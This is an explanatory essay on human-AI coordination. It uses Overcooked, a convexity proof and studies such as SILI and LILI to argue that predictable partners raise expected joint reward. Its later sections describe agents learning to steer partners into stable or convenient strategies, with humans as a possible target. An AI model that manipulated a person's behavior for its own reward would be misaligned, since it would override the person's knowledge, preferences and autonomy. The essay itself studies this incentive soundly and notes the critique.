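# Why making a partner's behavior simpler raises an agent's expected joint reward

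## Joint reward, conventions and what "simpler" means

In a standard test case in research on human-AI cooperation, a person and a software agent make soup together in a narrow kitchen and receive one shared score for what they deliver. There is little room to pass, so much of the agent's success depends on whether it can predict where the person will go next. This suggests that the agent's expected score rises when the human does the same thing every time. If this claim is right, an agent trained only to raise the shared score has an incentive to favor a predictable human and, where it can influence the human, to make them more predictable, even if no designer wrote that preference into it. How far the claim holds depends on how its terms are defined, especially "the same thing."

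### The terms, in the kitchen

Joint reward is the single score that the agent and its partner both receive for what they do together. A delivered soup earns both cooks the same points, no matter who carried the plate, so neither can gain points at the other's expense. The score depends only on the soups delivered, so it stays the same even if the person finds handling the onions tedious.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a cook's policy might include fetching a plate nine times out of ten when the soup is ready. A cook who chooses every action by tossing a coin also has a policy.

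The best response is the policy that earns the most reward against a given partner policy. If the person always walks clockwise around the central counter, the agent does best to walk clockwise too. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the partner as part of the agent's environment. The probability of the kitchen moving from one state to another is then an average over the partner's possible actions, weighted by how likely the partner's policy is to choose each one, so an erratic cook affects the agent in the same way as pots that moved at random.

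Two partners miscoordinate when each one's action would have been good with a different action from the other, but the two actions do not fit together. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. The person stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the room's layout, the pair does best if the person adds the onion and the agent serves the soup. But the person is about to pick up a plate. An agent that assumes an optimal partner keeps moving toward its own plates, so both cooks go to get plates for the same soup and the pot still lacks an onion.

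A convention is one of several workable ways of acting together, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it. In the best-known analysis, which the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1969, a convention is a regularity of behavior that solves a coordination problem in a group and could have been otherwise (*Convention for One Thought*, 2026). For example, some groups shake hands and others bow. Partners don't have to agree on a convention aloud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recalls David Hume's two men in a rowboat, who synchronize their strokes without any explicit agreement. In the kitchen, "both walk clockwise" and "both walk counterclockwise" are both conventions, but the partners collide if they walk in opposite directions. One convention may still be better than the other, because its direction may be the shorter way to the pot.

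### Overcooked and ad hoc teamwork

Most of the evidence comes from Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, and from research on ad hoc teamwork, the problem of cooperating with strangers. Researchers often use the game to study this problem.

Carroll and colleagues built their version of Overcooked from a commercial video game of the same name. Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which gives every player 20 points. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever lies in front. The researchers scored each team over 400 steps, so time spent blocking a partner costs soups. They used five layouts:

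- Cramped Room is a small shared space where the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts each cook in a better position for some jobs than for others.
- Coordination Ring makes both cooks travel around a loop between opposite corners.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a dish alone.
- Counter Circuit favors pairs who pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

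*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) describes the game as having a "common payoff", another term for joint reward.

Studies of the game usually report an agent's score with the partner it trained with (self-play) and its score with partners trained separately (cross-play). In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents on each layout. The two scores were almost the same in Cramped Room, at 259 and 257, but in Coordination Ring the score fell from 214 in self-play to 96 in cross-play. The ring has two equally viable strategies, so separately trained agents could adopt conflicting conventions, but much of the loss came from agents that failed in unfamiliar positions. When the researchers started the training games from a wider range of kitchen positions, cross-play in the ring rose to 198, even though the agents still trained separately. A low cross-play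 score alone is therefore weak evidence of miscoordination, and this applies to much of the older work on the game.

Gessler and colleagues responded with a harder version, OvercookedV2, in which players see only their surroundings and the required recipe appears on an indicator that only a nearby player can read. Players can lose points for wrong dishes. In one layout, agents that had scored 145 with their training partners averaged minus 81 with unfamiliar partners. The agents had come to rely on arbitrary signals, such as an ingredient left on the middle counter, that new partners didn't understand.

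Newer systems have largely closed that gap. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had large language models write kitchen policies as computer code and revise them after trial games. In the same layout, policies from Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 in self-play and 172 when paired with policies from independent runs. Both partners were programs written by the same model, so the result doesn't show how well such policies would do with a person.

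Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) made ad hoc teamwork a formal challenge in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, asking for agents that can collaborate with teammates they have never met, as people do in pick-up soccer. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, identify three assumptions behind the problem: the agent has had no chance to assign roles or train with its teammates, it cannot control their policies, and everyone shares a common objective. Individual teammates may also have their own aims, as long as these do not conflict with the shared objective. When all rewards are identical, the problem is called zero-shot coordination.

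The assumption about control still allows some influence. Mirsky and colleagues let the agent affect what its teammates do, as long as it works through the policies the teammates already have, which may include learning. *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) studies an agent that knows more about the environment than its teammate and tries to steer that teammate toward the best joint result. Other tests exclude most of this influence by design. Jing and colleagues kept each partner's policy fixed to isolate the agent's own ability to adapt, and found that the sequence models they tested often did worse than random play with unfamiliar teammates. Such a benchmark measures how well an agent adapts, but not whether it would make its partner simpler, because the partner's policy cannot change.

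### Three meanings of "simpler"

People who call a partner "simple" may mean any of three things. The partner may vary little, so that its next action in a given situation is nearly certain. It may be stationary, following the same policy in this game as in the last. Or it may be largely unresponsive, so that its actions hardly depend on the situation, its private knowledge or its preferences.

Variability has a standard measure, Shannon entropy. *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026) applies it to the policies of a human and an AI system in a given state. For actions a with probabilities p(a), the entropy in bits is

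H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

A cook who goes left or right with equal probability has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1, or 1 bit. If the cook goes left 80 percent of the time, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. If the cook always goes left, the entropy is zero. Entropy measures how spread out the actions are. Finding how much reward a wrong guess loses takes a separate calculation with payoffs.

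Entropy can describe the outcome of an interaction as well as a partner's actions, and the difference matters when comparing studies. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) applies it to the forecast outcome of the whole interaction, and reports that when people coordinate well, the outcome becomes apparent early and stays predictable. Two people can reach a predictable outcome even if each one's actions vary a good deal along the way.

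*Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) addresses non-stationarity, or change between games. In its model, the partner keeps the same strategy throughout a game but can change it before the next one, partly in response to what the agent did. Two successive strategies count as stable if the distance between them is below a set threshold. The paper's example is a volleyball teammate who sometimes digs for a ball that falls between the players and sometimes stays back. Even if the agent knows both habits well, it may not know which one it will face.

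For responsiveness, the usual measure is policy complexity, defined as the mutual information between situation and action. *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* writes it as

I(S;A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / P(a)]

where P(s) is how often situation s occurs, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in that situation, and P(a) is how often the person takes action a overall. With base-2 logarithms the result is in bits. If a cook acts the same way whatever happens, the two probabilities inside the logarithm are equal and the complexity is zero. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* accordingly uses "compress" for making a policy less dependent on the state.

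A partner can follow a strict rule and still look random to the agent. Suppose that each order calls for onion or tomato with equal probability, and that only the human can see the order slip. The human always follows the slip, but the agent just sees a hand reach for onions half the time and tomatoes the other half. The kitchen in OvercookedV2 has the same structure. In the layout that *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses, one player sees the recipe and the other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner carries.

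The table compares the slip-follower with three other cooks. Uncertainty for the agent means uncertainty before the cook reaches for anything.

| Cook | Uncertainty for the agent | Randomness once the slip is known | Policy complexity | Changes between games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes onion | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | No |
| Tosses a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | No |
| Follows the slip | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | No |
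| All onion or all tomato, picked at random for each game | 1 bit at the start of a game, then 0 | 0 bits within a game | 0 bits within a game | Yes |

Within a game, the first three number columns obey an identity from information theory:

H(A) = H(A|S) + I(S;A)

The agent's uncertainty about the cook's action, H(A), is the sum of the cook's randomness given the slip and the cook's policy complexity. A careless cook who follows the slip 80 percent of the time leaves the agent with 1 bit of uncertainty, of which 0.72 bits come from chance and 0.28 bits from the cook's response to the order. If the cook stopped making mistakes, an agent that cannot see the slip would still have 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it from the cook's response to the order. The agent's uncertainty falls only if the cook favors one ingredient, which means ignoring the slip at least some of the time, and it reaches zero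 if the cook always takes onion.

The measures can even rank policies in opposite orders. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* contrasts a policy of 3 bits, whose actions in a given state have low entropy, with a policy of 1 bit, whose actions have high entropy, so the more complex policy is the less random one. Lower complexity also reduces reward when the best action depends on the situation. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, penalized a learning agent for complexity in two grid mazes and found that simpler policies earned less, although they lost less immediately after the maze changed. Those agents worked alone. With a partner, a less responsive cook may be easier to work with, which could offset some of the loss.

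### How an agent changes its partner

An agent has no access to a person's policy, but it can still influence the person's behavior because people respond to what it does. Carroll and colleagues informally observed people learning to anticipate an agent's habits within a single game. In Coordination Ring, for example, agents trained by self-play kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. Over repeated games, these responses can become conventions specific to the pair, which *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) separates from the rules of the task. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes an Overcooked study in which people took over a growing share of the deliveries from their AI partner while the team's score stayed flat, so a person's role can shift without any gain in joint reward. People also seem to adjust more than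 current models do. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026), human players were the only group whose success rates rose consistently over the course of a game, across five types of partner.

Views differ on how an agent should use this influence. Wang and colleagues argue that it should get its partner to settle into one way of acting, because it is easier to learn a best response to a stable partner. Carroll and colleagues instead have the agent adapt to the human, and they attribute its gains to following the human's play. A more critical view is that the incentive to simplify a partner's behavior works against the human, since a joint reward that counts only soups can favor a predictable cook over one who acts on their own knowledge or preferences.

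## Why a fixed partner is worth more: the argument in numbers

A game with a single move shows why a partner's predictability raises the expected joint reward. Two cooks, a person and an agent, must choose at the same moment whether to go around the counter clockwise (A) or counterclockwise (B). If both choose A, the shorter way, the pair scores 10 points. If both choose B, it scores 6. If they choose different directions, they block each other and score 0. The agent also has a safe action, which is to stay at its station and make a small dish alone. This scores 5 points for the pair whatever the person does.

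| | Person chooses A | Person chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 10 | 0 |
| Agent chooses B | 0 | 6 |
| Agent plays safe | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the person chooses A 40 percent of the time, and the agent knows this but can't tell what the person will do this time. Choosing A earns the pair an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, and B earns 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. The safe action earns 5, so the agent stays at its station. If the person always made the same choice, the agent would match it, and the pair would score 10 with A or 6 with B. Both fixed habits beat this mixture. That isn't true of every mixture, but at least one fixed habit always does as well or better.

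### Why no mixture beats every fixed action

Write p(b) for the probability that the partner takes action b, and u(a,b) for the joint reward when the agent takes action a. The agent picks the action with the highest average reward, so it earns

V(p) = max over a of Σ p(b) u(a,b)

In the kitchen, if p is the probability that the person chooses A, V(p) is the largest of three numbers: 10p for choosing A, 6(1 − p) for choosing B, and 5 for playing safe. Each is a straight line when plotted against p. V falls from 6 to 5 along the line for B until p reaches 1/6, stays at 5 until p reaches 1/2, and then rises along the line for A to 10. Because V is the maximum of straight lines, it is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve.

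The general proof starts by mixing any two partner policies, q and r, with weight λ on q and 1 − λ on r.

1. For any one action a, the average reward against the mixture is λ times its average reward against q plus 1 − λ times its average reward against r.
2. Against q, no action earns more than V(q), and against r, none earns more than V(r). So a earns at most λV(q) + (1 − λ)V(r) against the mixture.
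3. This holds for every action, including the best one, so V(λq + (1 − λ)r) ≤ λV(q) + (1 − λ)V(r).

The inequality holds because the agent can choose different actions for q and r when it faces them separately, but has to use the same action for both when it faces the mixture.

A random partner is a mixture of fixed ones. The person who chooses A 40 percent of the time is a blend of "always A," with weight 0.4, and "always B," with weight 0.6. If V(b) stands for the reward with a partner fixed on b, then

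V(p) ≤ Σ p(b) V(b)

The right-hand side is an average, and an average can't exceed its largest term. So at least one of the actions the partner already takes some of the time would, if fixed, be worth at least as much as the mixture. An agent that can choose its partner's behavior therefore never needs a random partner. It can do equally well with a random partner only if a single action of its own is a best response to every action the partner takes.

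In economics, De Lara and Gossner (2019) use the same function in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* for a person who must decide without knowing the state of the world. They also show that it is convex because it is the maximum of a set of linear functions. In the kitchen, the unknown state is the partner's choice.

A parallel result holds for the pair as a whole. Chu and Halpern (2018), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy*, consider games in which all players receive the same payoff. A randomized joint strategy earns a weighted average of what deterministic strategies earn, so it can't beat the best of them. The best deterministic strategy is also a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when players in such a game make private observations,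 every optimal pair of policies is a mixture of deterministic optimal pairs. For tasks with many steps, *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves that at least one deterministic joint policy is optimal.

In these theorems, a deterministic rule assigns one action to each observation, so a cook who always follows the order slip is deterministic. A pair never needs a cook who acts at random, but its best cook may still be one who responds to the orders. Chu and Halpern prove that finding the best rules is NP-complete even for two players who each move once, if chance first determines what each player sees. No known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time as they grow.

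### What the agent loses by not knowing

If the agent learned the person's choice just before acting, it would match A 40 percent of the time and B 60 percent of the time. The pair would average 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6 points, which is 2.6 more than the agent earns by playing safe. Decision theorists call this difference the value of perfect information. It is the most points the agent should give up, on average, to learn the person's choice in advance. It also equals the difference between the two sides of the last inequality.

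If the person picked one direction at the start of each session, with the same 40 percent chance of A, and kept to it, the pair would also average 7.6, as long as the agent knew which direction it was. Over many sessions, the person would go clockwise as often as before, so the 2.6-point gain comes from predictability alone. If the person always chooses A, the pair gains another 2.4 points because it always takes the better route. If the person always chooses B, the pair still gains 2.6 points from predictability but loses 1.6 by never taking the better route, for a net gain of 1.

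The loss of 2.6 comes from both of the person's choices. The person chooses A 40 percent of the time, and the agent then scores 5 instead of the 10 it would have scored by matching, which adds 2 to the average loss. The person chooses B the other 60 percent of the time, and the agent then scores 5 instead of 6, which adds 0.6. All of this loss comes from hedging rather than miscoordination, since the agent gives up some reward to protect itself against a mismatch. A researcher who counted collisions in this kitchen would find none, and could wrongly conclude that the person's variability did not reduce the reward.

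Without the safe action, the agent would choose A, earn 4 points and lose 3.6 to miscoordination, so hedging reduces the loss by 1 point. With a person who chooses A 80 percent of the time, the agent stops hedging and chooses A. It then earns 8 of a possible 9.2 points and loses the other 1.2 to miscoordination.

The point at which the agent begins to hedge is closely related to risk dominance, which the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its action earns more against a partner who is equally likely to do either. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Both do best if they hunt the stag together, but hunting hares is often risk dominant. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* notes that against a hunter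 who plays at random, it is better to go for the smaller prey. In the kitchen, A and the safe action each earn 5 against a person who chooses at random. If the dish the agent makes alone were worth 6 points, the agent would go clockwise only with a person who chose A more than 60 percent of the time. The parallel isn't exact, because only the agent has a safe action here, but the threshold comes from the same calculation.

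People hedge too, and how often they should depends on the stakes. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (Gill, Prowse and Reddinger, 2026), more than 600 people chose repeatedly between a team task and a safe individual task. The team task pays T to each player if both choose it, but only M to a player who chooses it alone, while the individual task always pays I. A player concerned only with the current round should choose the team task if the probability that the other player does so is above (I − M)/(T − M). With the kitchen's numbers, T = 10, M = 0 and I = 5, the threshold is one half. If T rose to 20, it would fall to one quarter. Players could raise T by investing in the team before each choice. Most pairs coordinated on the team task, but some players chose the individual task even though the team task was always the efficient choice. Each player had a separate payoff,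 so this is evidence about hedging in general, not about joint reward in particular.

Learning agents can learn to avoid the best joint action for a similar reason. In an example from *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two agents choose among three actions. They earn 3 if both take A and lose 6 if only one does. An agent should avoid A if its partner takes it less than two fifths of the time. At the start of training, both agents explore at random and take A only a third of the time, so each learns to avoid it. *Negotiated Reasoning* (2023) distinguishes this training problem from a loss in execution, which exists whenever agents would do better if they knew each other's actions. The 2.6 points in the kitchen are a loss in execution.

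Some researchers train agents to hedge on purpose. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, have each agent prepare for a partner who departs from expected behavior in the most damaging way, with a penalty that keeps the departures plausible. A parameter τ sets how cautious the agent is. Applied to the kitchen, their formula gives choosing A a risk-adjusted value of

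−(1/τ) ln(p e^(−10τ) + 1 − p)

If the person chooses A 80 percent of the time, this value is close to 8 when τ is close to 0, and it falls to 5 when τ reaches about 0.28. An agent with a higher τ is more cautious and ranks the safe action above A, even though the safe action earns 3 points less on average. Caution can still be worthwhile if the agent is wrong about how its partner behaves. On several collaborative tasks, Qu and colleagues' agents worked more reliably with unfamiliar partners than agents trained by a standard method did.

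### When less variability lowers the reward

The proof guarantees that some fixed action is at least as good as the mixture, but other fixed actions may be worse. A person who chooses A 80 percent of the time gives the pair 8 points on average. If that person always chose B, their variability would fall from 0.72 bits to zero, but the pair would average only 6 points.

| Chance that the person chooses A | Variability | Agent's best action | Average score | Score with perfect foresight | Loss |
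|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | B | 5.4 | 6.4 | 1.0, from miscoordination |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | Safe | 5 | 6.8 | 1.8, from hedging |
| 40% | 0.97 bits | Safe | 5 | 7.6 | 2.6, from hedging |
| 60% | 0.97 bits | A | 6 | 8.4 | 2.4, from miscoordination |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | A | 8 | 9.2 | 1.2, from miscoordination |
| 100% | 0 bits | A | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Entropy is the same whether a person chooses A 20 percent or 80 percent of the time, yet the pair scores 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. Reducing entropy can also leave the score unchanged. If the person goes from choosing A 40 percent of the time to 20 percent, entropy falls by a quarter, but the agent keeps playing safe and the pair still scores 5. Settling on B raises the score only if the person previously chose A less than 60 percent of the time.

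An agent trained on joint reward alone therefore has no incentive to reduce entropy for its own sake. It gains by moving the person toward behavior with a higher V. If the person already favors A, that means encouraging A and avoiding anything that would push them toward B. If a designer added a bonus for having a predictable partner, the bonus would be the same for either habit, and a large enough one could make the total reward for settling on B higher than for leaving the person at 80 percent. The game also leaves out any loss from switching a pair from B to A once B is its convention.

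*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separately estimates how uncertain an agent is about its situation and how much it would gain by knowing the situation before it acts. Even a very uncertain agent gains little if knowing the situation would hardly change what it can achieve. Predictability isn't all that matters in human coordination either. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* reports that two other properties, which it calls value alignment and advantage awareness, also distinguished successful coordination from failure.

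### Predicting the person instead

An agent that could foresee each of the person's choices would gain the 2.6 points without the person changing. It would average 7.6 points, more than with a person fixed on B and less than with a person fixed on A.

Simplifying the person's behavior and predicting it are substitutes, because each makes the other less valuable. A forecast adds nothing if the agent already knows that the person always takes the same action. With a perfect forecast, the agent's average score is 6 + 4p. This is linear in p, so reducing variability has no benefit of its own, although the score still rises if the person chooses A more often.

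An imperfect forecast may be worth much less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose the agent has a forecast that is equally accurate for both choices, and the person still chooses A 40 percent of the time. A forecast that is right 60 percent of the time or less is worth nothing, because even when it predicts A, the chance of A is at most one half and the agent gains nothing by leaving its station. The average score rises to 5.5 at 70 percent accuracy, 6.08 at 80 percent, and 6.84 at 90 percent.

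De Lara and Gossner prove that information has value only if it might make a currently best action no longer best. In one of their examples, a decision-maker chooses among options that pay 3 or 0, 2 or 2, and 0 or 2.5, depending on which of two states holds. The option that always pays 2 is best whenever the probability of the second state is between 1/3 and 4/5, so news that leaves the probability in that range has no value. When two actions are tied, as A and the safe action are with a partner who chooses A half the time, even slight evidence about the partner's next move has some value.

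Experiments with people suggest that prediction can remove the harm done by variability. *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?* (Sabu, Curioni and colleagues, 2020) describes pairs of people joined by an elastic band while each tried to hit a sequence of targets. One member of each pair was working with the researchers and moved so that the band's pull on the participant varied either a lot or a little. When this partner followed a new sequence on every repetition, participants missed by an average of 1.03 centimeters in the high-variability group and 0.86 in the low-variability group. In a second experiment, the partner repeated the same sequence so that participants could learn it, and the errors were 0.85 and 0.88 centimeters, with no significant difference between the groups. These figures measure the participant's own accuracy, so they support the argument only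 indirectly. The paper also describes earlier work in which people who could perceive little of what their partner was doing made their own timing more regular, which suggests that people simplify their own behavior when prediction is hard.

Prediction also helps in Overcooked. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compares three versions of an agent playing with people on five layouts. The version that predicted the person's behavior and chose its actions accordingly had the highest average reward on every layout, and the version without prediction had the lowest. The advantage was statistically significant in most comparisons. With prediction, if a soup was ready and the agent expected the person to deliver it, the agent could prepare onions for the next pot.

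The person can also announce a direction before moving. An agent that can ask should do so if asking lowers the reward by less than 2.6 points. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to conversation, using a model with almost the same structure as the kitchen game. A bartender hears "What drinks do you have?" and doesn't know whether the customer wants a cocktail or a soft drink. Listing only one kind is worth 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, while listing everything is worth 1 − δ either way. If the likelier guess is wrong with probability ε, the bartender's expected loss from not asking is the smaller of ε and δ, so uncertainty matters little when δ is small.

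The 125 participants in their first experiment behaved this way. Uncertainty made them more likely to ask what the customer wanted when there were many drinks to list, but had no clear effect when there were few. The results of the second experiment fit less well. People were more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. But while any uncertainty made them more inclined to ask, they were no more inclined with three possibilities than with two.

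An announcement helps only if the agent can believe it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that people should sometimes believe messages that don't directly affect payoffs, but that such messages don't generally lead to efficient outcomes. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, describes two conditions for belief from earlier work. Joseph Farrell proposed that a statement about one's plans deserves belief if it is self-committing, meaning that the speaker has a reason to follow through if others believe it. Robert Aumann argued that it must also be self-signaling, meaning that the speaker wants others to believe it only if it is true. In the kitchen, "I'm going clockwise" meets both conditions. If the agent believes it and goes clockwise, the person does best to go clockwise too. A person who planned to go the other way would not want to mislead the agent, because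 neither of them scores if they collide.

Experiments on such messages have had mixed results. *A Test of Aumann's Conjecture* reports a high degree of coordination on the best equilibrium when one player sent a written signal and then acted. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) found that in games where one action was less risky, two-way messages always led to the best equilibrium, but one-way messages did not.

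Messages often change what partners do as well as revealing it. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) reports that in a stag hunt with four language models, allowing each model a one-word message raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 percent. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports on four small language models that played repeated games with and without messages. Messages cut how often the models switched actions between rounds from 63.8 to 18.9 percent, and the models earned more. The messages made the partners themselves steadier, so better information can't account for the whole gain. In the kitchen, a person who expects the agent to listen has no reason to announce B, so they can announce A every time, and the pair scores 10 instead of 7.6.

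### What each assumption does

The convexity proof does not depend on common payoffs, so it applies to any agent that maximizes its own reward. A goalkeeper, for example, would do best against a penalty taker who always shot to the same side, but the penalty taker would soon start varying their shots. Common payoffs give the partner a reason to keep to the fixed action, since the person in the kitchen gains as much as the agent from always choosing A.

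Common payoffs also ensure that better information can't lower the best score the pair can reach, since the partners can always agree to ignore it. *Continuity Properties of Value Functions in Information Structures* (2021) points out that in general games, extra information can hurt the player who receives it. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) gives an example in which more information leaves every player on both teams worse off. This can happen because players behave differently when they or others know more, whereas the value of perfect information is calculated with p held fixed.

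The gap of 2.6 arises because the agent and the person choose at the same time. The agent must pick one action before it sees the person's choice, so V is the maximum over actions of the average reward. If the agent moved second, it could choose the best action for each case, and its score would be the average of the maximums, 6 + 4p. A person who always chose A would still be the best partner, but only because A is the better route.

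The proof assumes no private information, so the reward can depend on the two actions alone. If the better direction depended on an order slip that only the person could see, the proof would still support a fixed rule over a random one, but the best rule might be to follow the slip. This matters for the view that the agent should be the one to adapt.

Finally, the agent earns V(p) only if it knows p. If it believes that the person chooses A 60 percent of the time when the true figure is 40 percent, it will choose A and average 4 points instead of 5. A habit also adds nothing to the score until the agent notices it. If a person has just settled on A but the agent still puts the chance of A at 40 percent, the agent will stay at its station, and the pair will score 5. How long this lasts depends on how quickly the agent learns its partner's behavior.

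## The view that an agent should settle its partner

An agent whose partner keeps changing has to keep relearning the partner's behavior, and it scores poorly while it does. Suppose the person in the kitchen picks a direction, with a 40 percent chance of A, keeps to it for several games and then picks again. The agent stays at its station, earning 5 points a game, until it recognizes the person's habit, and then matches it. If recognition takes four games, the pair averages 7.34 points a game when the person picks again every 40 games, but 5.52 when the person picks again every five, only about half a point more than the agent would earn by always staying at its station.

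Wang and colleagues propose that an agent first steady its partner, so that it needs to learn only one best response, and then optimize for reward. They accept that an agent with an accurate model of how its partner changes should steer the partner toward whatever earns the most over time. But to get such a model, the agent must estimate the partner's current strategy from little data, learn how one strategy leads to the next, and learn a best response to each. In their volleyball example, one player steps back from the ball, and the teammate settles into going for it.

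### How the stability reward works

In the model, the partner can change strategy only between games. The agent never observes z(j), the strategy in game j, which affects how the situation changes after each of the agent's actions and how much reward the action earns. The partner's next strategy depends on the last one and on τ(j), the record of the game just played:

z(j + 1) ~ T( · | z(j), τ(j))

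This is called a hidden-parameter Markov decision process, a decision problem in which an unseen setting changes the rules from one game to the next. If the partner stops changing, the setting becomes constant and the agent faces an ordinary learning problem.

The agent can't see its partner's strategy, so it learns to estimate it. One neural network, the encoder, takes the record of the previous game and predicts the partner's strategy for the next one. Because the training data doesn't include the true strategies, the encoder learns through a second network, the decoder, which uses the encoder's estimate to predict what will happen in the next game and how much reward each action will earn. The two networks train together to make the decoder's predictions more accurate, so the estimates tend to capture only the differences between strategies that affect the task.

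The stability reward is minus the distance between the last two estimates, and the agent trains on a weighted total:

R_stable = −d(z(j), z(j − 1))

R_total = (1 − β) · R_task + β · R_stable

The agent is rewarded only for the task when β is 0 and only for keeping the partner's strategy stable when β is 1. In most of the tests, the encoder sorted strategies into categories, and the stability reward was 0 if the category stayed the same and −1 if it changed. The agent can't change the partner's strategy mid-game, so the stability reward arrives one game later. The agent therefore maximizes its total reward over all games, with later games counting for less.

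The measure compares only consecutive games. A partner who strictly alternates between A and B is perfectly predictable, yet gets the worst possible stability score. Wang and colleagues chose this comparison because a partner who switches erratically among a few familiar strategies would look stable by a longer-run standard.

### Seven simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues call their method Stable Influencing of Latent Intent, or SILI. They compared it with five alternatives:

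- SAC (soft actor-critic) is the standard learning algorithm on which SILI is built, and it has no model of the partner.
- LILI, SILI's predecessor, models the partner but has no stability reward.
- SMiRL rewards the agent for reaching familiar situations.
- Stable is SILI with β set to 1.
- Oracle receives the partner's true strategy.

| Task | The agent's aim | When the partner settles | Result for SILI |
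|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 3 goals | Get close to an unseen partner on a circle | The agent ends the game outside the circle | Highest reward, level with Oracle |
| Circle, 8 goals | Same | Same | Steadied the partner and beat the baselines |
| Circle, continuous | Same, with any point on the circle possible | Same | Steadied the partner, as did Oracle |
| Circle, unequal | Same, with two unstable goals nearby and a stable one farther away | The partner is at the stable goal | Avoided chasing the unstable goals |
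| Driving | Pass a slower car without a collision | The agent moves into the left lane early | The only method to avoid all collisions |
| Robot arm | Reach whichever of three goals the partner has chosen | The arm ends the game above a set height | Level with Oracle |
| Speaker and listener | Reach a place that the speaker names in a changing code | The agent goes near the speaker | Beat every baseline, including Oracle |

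The speaker task gives the view its strongest support. The agent must reach one of three places, but only the speaker knows which one, and the meaning of the speaker's messages keeps changing unless the agent makes a detour from the goal to visit the speaker. SILI learned to make the detour after about 250 games and then learned what the messages meant. LILI stabilized the speaker only after about 1,250 games, lost task reward while doing so, and didn't keep the speaker stable.

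Oracle did worse than SILI because it still had to learn what each message meant under each code, and there are six possible codes if every place has its own message. In the one-move kitchen game, predicting a partner could replace settling it only because the agent already knew its best response to each action. An agent that is still learning its responses gains less from predicting its partner. The comparison between Oracle and SILI is weakened by an inconsistency in the paper about what Oracle received. The main text lists the speaker's code, but an appendix lists the speaker's position, which would have helped much less.

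The results also depend on β. In the three-goal circle, the agent learned to steady its partner only when β was at least 0.4, and its task reward was highest between 0.4 and 0.8. Above that range it neglected the task. The researchers found that changing β during training could work well, because the agent should learn to steady the partner before it learns a best response.

In all seven tasks, the partner followed a script that made it settle when the agent treated it in a certain way. The tests show that an agent can discover how to settle such a partner, but not that people can be settled this way. Wang and colleagues left human partners to future work.

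### Influence for the task reward alone

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduces LILI, short for Learning and Influencing Latent Intent. LILI uses the same kind of encoder and decoder, but the agent maximizes only its task reward over many games. The agent influences its partner when some of the partner's strategies lead to more reward than others. In three simulated tasks where all strategies led to the same reward, LILI did no better than a version that considered only the current game.

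In another task, the agent had to reach an unseen target on a circle. After each game, the target moved clockwise if the agent had finished inside the circle and counterclockwise if it had finished outside. The version that considered only the current game followed the target accurately. LILI alternated between finishing inside and outside, which kept the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point, and it earned more reward. Maximizing the task reward made the partner more convenient but not stable in Wang and colleagues' sense, because the target still moved after every game.

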